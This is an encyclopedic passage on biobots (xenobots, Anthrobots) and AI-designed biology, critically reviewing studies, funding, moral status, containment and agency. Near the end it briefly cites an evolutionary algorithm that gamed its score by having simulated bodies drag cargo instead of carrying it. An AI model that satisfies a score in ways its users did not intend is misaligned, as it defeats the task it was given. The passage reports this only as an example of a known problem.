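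Kriegman and colleagues simulated one application, the assembly of tiny electrical circuits. C-shaped xenobots moved through a simulated dish of loose cells, batteries, lights and sticky wires, and sometimes switched on a light by accidentally pushing a wire into place. The program divided their offspring between two new dishes with more parts and cells, then repeated the process. After 50 rounds of division, the swarms had switched on 5,024 lights, and the total was growing with the square of time. The result depends on an ever larger supply of frog cells and on replication that does not die out, but the best living lineage stopped after four generations.

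## Later biobots and the debate on AI-designed life, 2023 to 2026

After 2021, Levin's laboratory turned to biobots that no computer had designed. It grew one kind from human airway cells and studied gene activity in the simplest frog xenobots. Meanwhile, researchers elsewhere began using AI to design living material, mostly by writing proteins and DNA rather than arranging cells. People use "AI-designed life" for both kinds of work, although the two differ in what is designed and in their risks.

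### Anthrobots

In *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) asked whether only frog embryos could produce self-moving clusters. They took airway cells from adult human donors and grew them in a gel for two weeks. The cells multiplied into hollow balls with cilia facing the inner cavity. The team then dissolved the gel and moved the balls into liquid in non-stick dishes. Within about a week the balls had rearranged so that their cilia faced outward, and many began to swim.

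These Anthrobots measure 30 to 500 micrometers across and live for several weeks. About half of the 2,281 that the team examined never moved, although most had cilia. Among those that moved, larger bodies covered in cilia tended to swim straight, while those with cilia gathered on one side tended to circle. This correlation is based on only about 30 swimmers, and the team says it has not shown that shape causes the behavior.

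The Anthrobot study used algorithms only to sort the finished bodies and their movements into types. Nobody carved the Anthrobots or used a computer to choose their shapes, and none of the study's seven authors lists a Vermont affiliation. Three other groups had recently made similar balls of cells and called them organoids, meaning laboratory-grown models of an organ. Critics could therefore call Anthrobots organoids under a new name, much as xenobots have been called animal caps under a new name.

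The team also tested Anthrobots on damaged tissue by scraping a line through a flat layer of human nerve cells. Single Anthrobots could travel along the scratch. The researchers then let several fuse into a larger cluster and placed it across the gap. In five of ten trials, the cluster stayed attached to both sides for three days, and each time nerve cells grew across the gap beneath it, about as densely as in the undamaged layer. The team saw no regrowth when it laid a piece of agarose, an inert jelly, over a scratch for four days.

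The agarose test shows that passive contact was not enough. But the team did not report testing a living cluster that could not swim, such as an ordinary airway organoid, so the effect may not have depended on movement. The researchers do not know which property of the Anthrobots mattered, and they note that a layer of cells in a dish lacks the immune reactions of a real wound.

Levin's account makes the Anthrobots sound more independent than they were. In *Ethics and the New Biology*, an episode of the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, he told undergraduates that Anthrobots "will come and they'll sit down" in a cluster and start repairing the gap. In the published experiment, the researchers assembled and placed the clusters.

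### The Anthrobot life cycle

In *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots*, Gumuskaya, Davey and colleagues (2025) followed Anthrobots from formation to death. According to the 2023 abstract, each Anthrobot begins as a single cell, but when the team tracked 28 of them in the gel, 16 never grew, nine formed through mergers and only three grew from a single cell.

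The team also stabbed 23 Anthrobots with a hypodermic needle. Sixteen regained their original shape, six recovered partly and one did not recover. Nearly all the recovery took place in the first 20 minutes, and Anthrobots that the needle cut in two stayed in two pieces. The recovery looks more like tissue springing back than the regrowth of a lost part.

The study found that 8,992 of 22,518 transcripts (the RNA copies that cells make from their genes) differed between the source cells and newly formed Anthrobots. The researchers conclude that becoming an Anthrobot has a major effect on which genes are active. But they collected these Anthrobots on the day the gel dissolved, when the cilia still faced inward and the balls could not swim. Until then, the method is much like that for growing ordinary airway organoids, so much of the change may come from forming any ball of airway tissue. More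 changes had appeared by day 10, once the cilia faced outward.

The paper also reports that Anthrobots measured younger than the cells they came from on an epigenetic clock, which estimates age from chemical marks on DNA. In the text, the source cells have an average age of 25 years and ten-day-old Anthrobots 18.7, a fall of 25%. One of the paper's charts gives 23.7 and 19.1, a fall of 19%. By day 25 the average was back up to 20. All the cells came from one donor, who was 21.

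Flat airway tissue grown from the same cells came out older than the Anthrobots, at 25.7 years, so time in the laboratory alone does not explain the result. But the paper mentions earlier evidence that three-dimensional culture can reduce signs of aging, which could explain the difference without anything specific to Anthrobots. The paper suggests, but does not test, that the cells respond to signals that they are part of an embryo.

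### Basal xenobots and sound

Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality in cells*, asked which genes frog cells switch on after they leave the embryo. They cut out animal caps and left them for a week at 14 degrees Celsius. The caps became basal xenobots, which were neither sculpted nor designed by computer. The researchers were all affiliated with Tufts or the Wyss Institute.

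The team compared three pools of 50 xenobots with three pools of ten whole embryos of the same age. In the xenobots, 1,962 transcripts were markedly more abundant and 5,053 markedly less abundant. The team set aside the less abundant ones because a ball of skin lacks transcripts specific to gut or muscle. The increases could also reflect the difference in tissue, since skin makes up only about a tenth of an embryo. A body made entirely of skin will have a higher proportion of every skin transcript even if its cells have not changed.

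The researchers therefore removed the genes listed for embryonic skin in a published single-cell atlas. They also removed duplicates and genes they could not match to a human equivalent, leaving 537 genes. They acknowledge that the atlas describes younger embryos than they used, but point out that skin cells have already specialized by that age. Genes that normal skin switches on later could still have passed the filter. Genes for building cilia remained prominent after filtering, which is one reason to suspect that some ordinary skin genes got through. The researchers think xenobots may instead be replacing their ciliated cells faster. Skin from embryos of the same age would have been a better comparison than whole embryos.

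Two of the paper's broader claims are weaker. The authors report more variation between individual xenobots than between individual embryos, and suggest that the cells are exploring ways to adapt. But they measured pooled samples rather than individuals, and differences between handmade batches could also produce this variation. They also found that 3.5% of the 537 genes are known to switch on after an animal dies, compared with 1.6% of skin genes in general, and suggest that the cells may have experienced the making of the xenobot as the death of the embryo. The 3.5% amounts to about 19 genes, most of them linked to immunity, stress and insulin, and cutting the tissue might be enough to activate many of them.

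The 537 also included genes involved in hearing, so the team tested whether xenobots respond to sound. It filmed seven mature xenobots for ten minutes before, during and after a 300-hertz vibration. During the vibration they swam faster and in straighter arcs, and afterwards went back to circling. Nine one-day-old xenobots, which had no cilia yet, did not move, so the vibration was not pushing the bodies around. Five embryos of the same age, gliding on their cilia, did not change their movement.

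The embryo control is flawed because the team gave the embryos tricaine, an anesthetic, to stop their muscles from moving them, and tricaine also blocks responses to sensation. The paper does not describe giving it to the xenobots, so the embryos may have failed to respond because of the drug. The researchers also did not switch off any of the hearing genes, so it is unknown whether those genes are involved in the response.

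Even so, this is the best evidence so far that an outside signal can change how a whole xenobot moves. The effect could give researchers a way to control xenobots, but it does not show that they can steer by what they sense, since they did not swim toward or away from anything.

### What the computer has designed since 2021

The C-shaped parent xenobots of 2021 appear to be the last organisms built from living cells to an algorithm's design. No later example is evident from ICDO or Kriegman's group at Northwestern, although a less publicized one may exist. The 2025 workshop's definition of a computationally designed organism excludes both anthrobots and basal xenobots.

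Other researchers have not overtaken them. In *Bioengineering hybrid artificial life*, Sibanda and Nitschke (2025) reviewed attempts to evolve problem-solving synthetic organisms and concluded that the goal is not yet practical. Researchers have evolved many artificial creatures in software and in robots, but have done relatively little to test such designs in biological material. When AI helps with laboratory evolution, it usually predicts which protein or DNA variants are worth testing.

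Designing genetic sequences is a different task from designing xenobots. Kriegman's algorithm arranged blocks of frog tissue without changing the frog's genome. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models trained on DNA to write whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked. *An Evidence-Grounded Multi-Agent System for High-Level Bio-Robot Design* (2026) describes AI agents that design genetic circuits, sets of interacting genes that let a cell sense something and respond. The paper uses the term "bio-robot" for the result even if it cannot move, so the term now covers things that have little in common with a xenobot.

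The largest new program, AI BioDesign, also works with sequences. It began in September 2026 and brings together the Allen Institute, the University of Washington and the Fred Hutch Cancer Center in Seattle. According to Axios' *Seattle science powerhouses bet big on AI-designed biology* (2026), it will run for at least five years on nearly $95 million, of which $46.1 million goes to the Allen Institute, $43.8 million to the university and $4.7 million to Fred Hutch. AI models will propose designs, and scientists will build and test many at once and feed the results back into the models. The Allen Institute hopes this will lead to drugs, cells that remove cancer and enzymes that break down plastic.

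The money comes from the Fund for Science and Technology, which Paul Allen's estate finances. The fund's announcement, *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence* (2026), does not mention xenobots or the Tufts center. Allen's fortune paid for the founding of Levin's center and is now funding a different approach with more than nine times the original $10 million.

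| Work | Object of the design | Designer |
|---|---|---|
| Walking xenobots, 2020 | Body shape and placement of muscle | Evolutionary algorithm, within limits set by people |
| C-shaped xenobots, 2021 | Shape of the parent only | Evolutionary algorithm |
| Anthrobots, 2023 | Conditions in which the cells grow | People |
| Basal xenobots, 2025 | Nothing beyond the choice of tissue | People |
| Bacteriophage genomes, 2025 | The whole DNA sequence of a virus | AI models trained on DNA |
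| AI BioDesign, from 2026 | Proteins, genes and other biological functions | AI models, with laboratory tests |

AI-written genomes and xenobots raise different policy questions. Anyone can send a DNA sequence as a computer file, and organisms pass it on when they reproduce, so rules for AI-written genomes have to cover who may use the most capable models and who may manufacture the DNA. A xenobot does not pass on its shape, and someone has to make it by hand from fresh embryos, so the main questions are about laboratory practice and release into the environment.

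### Moral status

The ethicist Simon Coghlan and Kobi Leins, a specialist in international law, raised the main objections in January 2020, soon after the first xenobot paper. In *Not bot, not beast*, an article in The Conversation, they warned that people could use xenobots maliciously. They also wrote that xenobots might need senses and a nervous system for complex tasks, which could make them sentient.

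Levin and Bongard discussed the same questions later that year with the philosopher Jeantine Lunshof. Harvard Medical School's *A conversation with Jeantine Lunshof about the ethical implications of Xenobots* describes her as working closely with their team, so this was not an outside review. The three agreed that later biobots would probably have nervous systems. But they denied that a nervous system determines whether a being deserves moral consideration, since organisms without nerves can also learn and make decisions.

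Levin has since gone further, arguing on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast that intelligence goes "all the way down", from people to cells and the molecules inside them, and that a strict division between humans and machines will lead to moral lapses. This view is in tension with the 2025 life-cycle paper, in which Gumuskaya and colleagues, including Levin, say that Anthrobots avoid some ethical problems partly because they need no brain tissue. The lack of a brain offers little reassurance if minds do not depend on brains.

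The ordinary view seems safer for present biobots, because they have no nerve cells and nobody has shown that they feel, learn or prefer anything. The life-cycle paper says that tests of learning and preference in Anthrobots are under way, and a clear positive result would be a reason to reconsider.

Few researchers in the field have written about such questions. Mestre, Astobiza and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics and responsibility in biohybrid robotics research*, searched for publications on robots that are at least partly alive and found 1,648. Only 11 mentioned ethics in the title or abstract, and only five of those were relevant. The review proposes compulsory ethical impact assessments, guidelines for the humane treatment of biobots that might be sentient, and clear responsibility for harm. It also recommends involving the public early, partly to prevent a moral panic that could lead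 to blunt regulation.

In the joint essay by Blackiston and colleagues, Kriegman argues that the most pressing ethical concern in xenobot research is the carbon footprint of the simulations. He hopes that more direct search methods will cut it by several orders of magnitude.

### Containment and misuse

Levin and Bongard consider xenobots much less dangerous than viruses or engineered bacteria, which are already good at reproducing. In 2020 they described xenobots as biodegradable, hard to make in quantity, unable to reproduce and limited to less than 14 days of life. A year later their group reported kinematic self-replication. Xenobots can copy themselves only when someone supplies loose frog cells, and Blackiston calls the process fragile and dependent on careful adjustment by the investigator, so the finding did not make them hard to contain. But it does show that reassurances based on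 current abilities can quickly become outdated.

Pai and colleagues note that added glucose can greatly extend xenobots' short lifespan. Kriegman points out that frog xenobots can also survive in fresh water without food, whereas robots made of mammalian cells would need a special medium and controlled carbon dioxide levels. By that reasoning, an escaped Anthrobot would probably die sooner than an escaped xenobot.

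Today's biobots are easy to contain mainly because they can do so little. A xenobot that cleaned up a river would have to survive there, probably in large numbers, and predators could eat it. Mestre and colleagues imagine living ocean-cleaning devices that degrade on schedule but still enter the food chain. Levin and Bongard accept that longer-lived biobots may need a built-in kill mechanism, and that malicious work would be hard to detect. Their argument that the risk is low is convincing for a ball of frog skin in a dish, but not for the products they hope to make.

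### The cost of not doing the research

Levin responds to critics that caution also harms people. In his talk on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, he says that people often discuss scientific risk as if everything were fine now. He receives about a dozen emails a day from people in severe pain or illness, and he calls it "a kind of moral cowardice" to leave their problems alone. He also discloses that three companies have come out of the work.

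He is right that delay can do harm, but the amount of harm depends on how likely this research is to help. No one has yet reported treating an animal with an Anthrobot, and xenobots had no practical use as of 2022. His argument is stronger for the laboratory's regeneration work, which has made frogs regrow legs using drugs that change cells' electrical state. The argument does not show that funders should choose biobots over other medical research, which might help the same patients sooner. Nor is it a reason to oppose oversight, since reviewers such as Mestre and colleagues want rules for the research rather than an end to it.

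### Existential risk

Levin and Bongard also argue that humanity's survival into the next century depends on learning to predict and control systems of many interacting parts, such as financial markets and networks of connected devices. They say that people are surrounded by such systems but cannot predict what they will do, and that biobots would be a safe place to learn. Gumuskaya and colleagues similarly call biobots a "safe, highly tractable sandbox" for studying complex systems.

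Biobot research has so far produced surprises but no rules for predicting them. Levin's group presents the nerve-cell repair and the response to sound as results that no one could have expected, and according to the 2025 life-cycle paper, the rules governing Anthrobots' movement are still unknown. Even if researchers found them, those rules might depend on features such as cilia and sticky cells, which have no equivalent in a market. The claim would be more persuasive if someone used a finding from biobots to predict how another kind of collective behaves, but there is no sign that anyone has.

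A narrower link to AI safety has better support. Levin and Bongard note that a program that optimizes a score may solve a problem in a way its user did not want. In the 2020 simulations, some bodies dragged their cargo instead of carrying it, which is a useful small example of this known problem. It would be just as useful if nobody had made a living xenobot.

### Xenobots and theories of agency

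The question of whether biobots act for themselves underlies much of this debate. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) propose a theory of what separates an agent from a system that only maintains itself. Under their theory, an agent must use an internal process that it maintains itself to anticipate what may happen and adjust how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly. Neither persisting, as a flame does, nor copying itself is enough to make a system an agent.

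López-Díaz and Gershenson treat xenobots as "stress tests" for the theory rather than decisive evidence for it. They would not simply call xenobots organisms, robots or agents, because people engineer some of a xenobot's organization while the cells produce the rest. They suggest ways to measure agency, such as disrupting the supposed internal process and seeing whether the system still adapts, but they have not yet applied these measures to xenobots. The response to sound would not pass such a test as it stands, because the xenobots sped up while the vibration lasted and returned to circling when it stopped, which a simple reaction could explain without anticipation.
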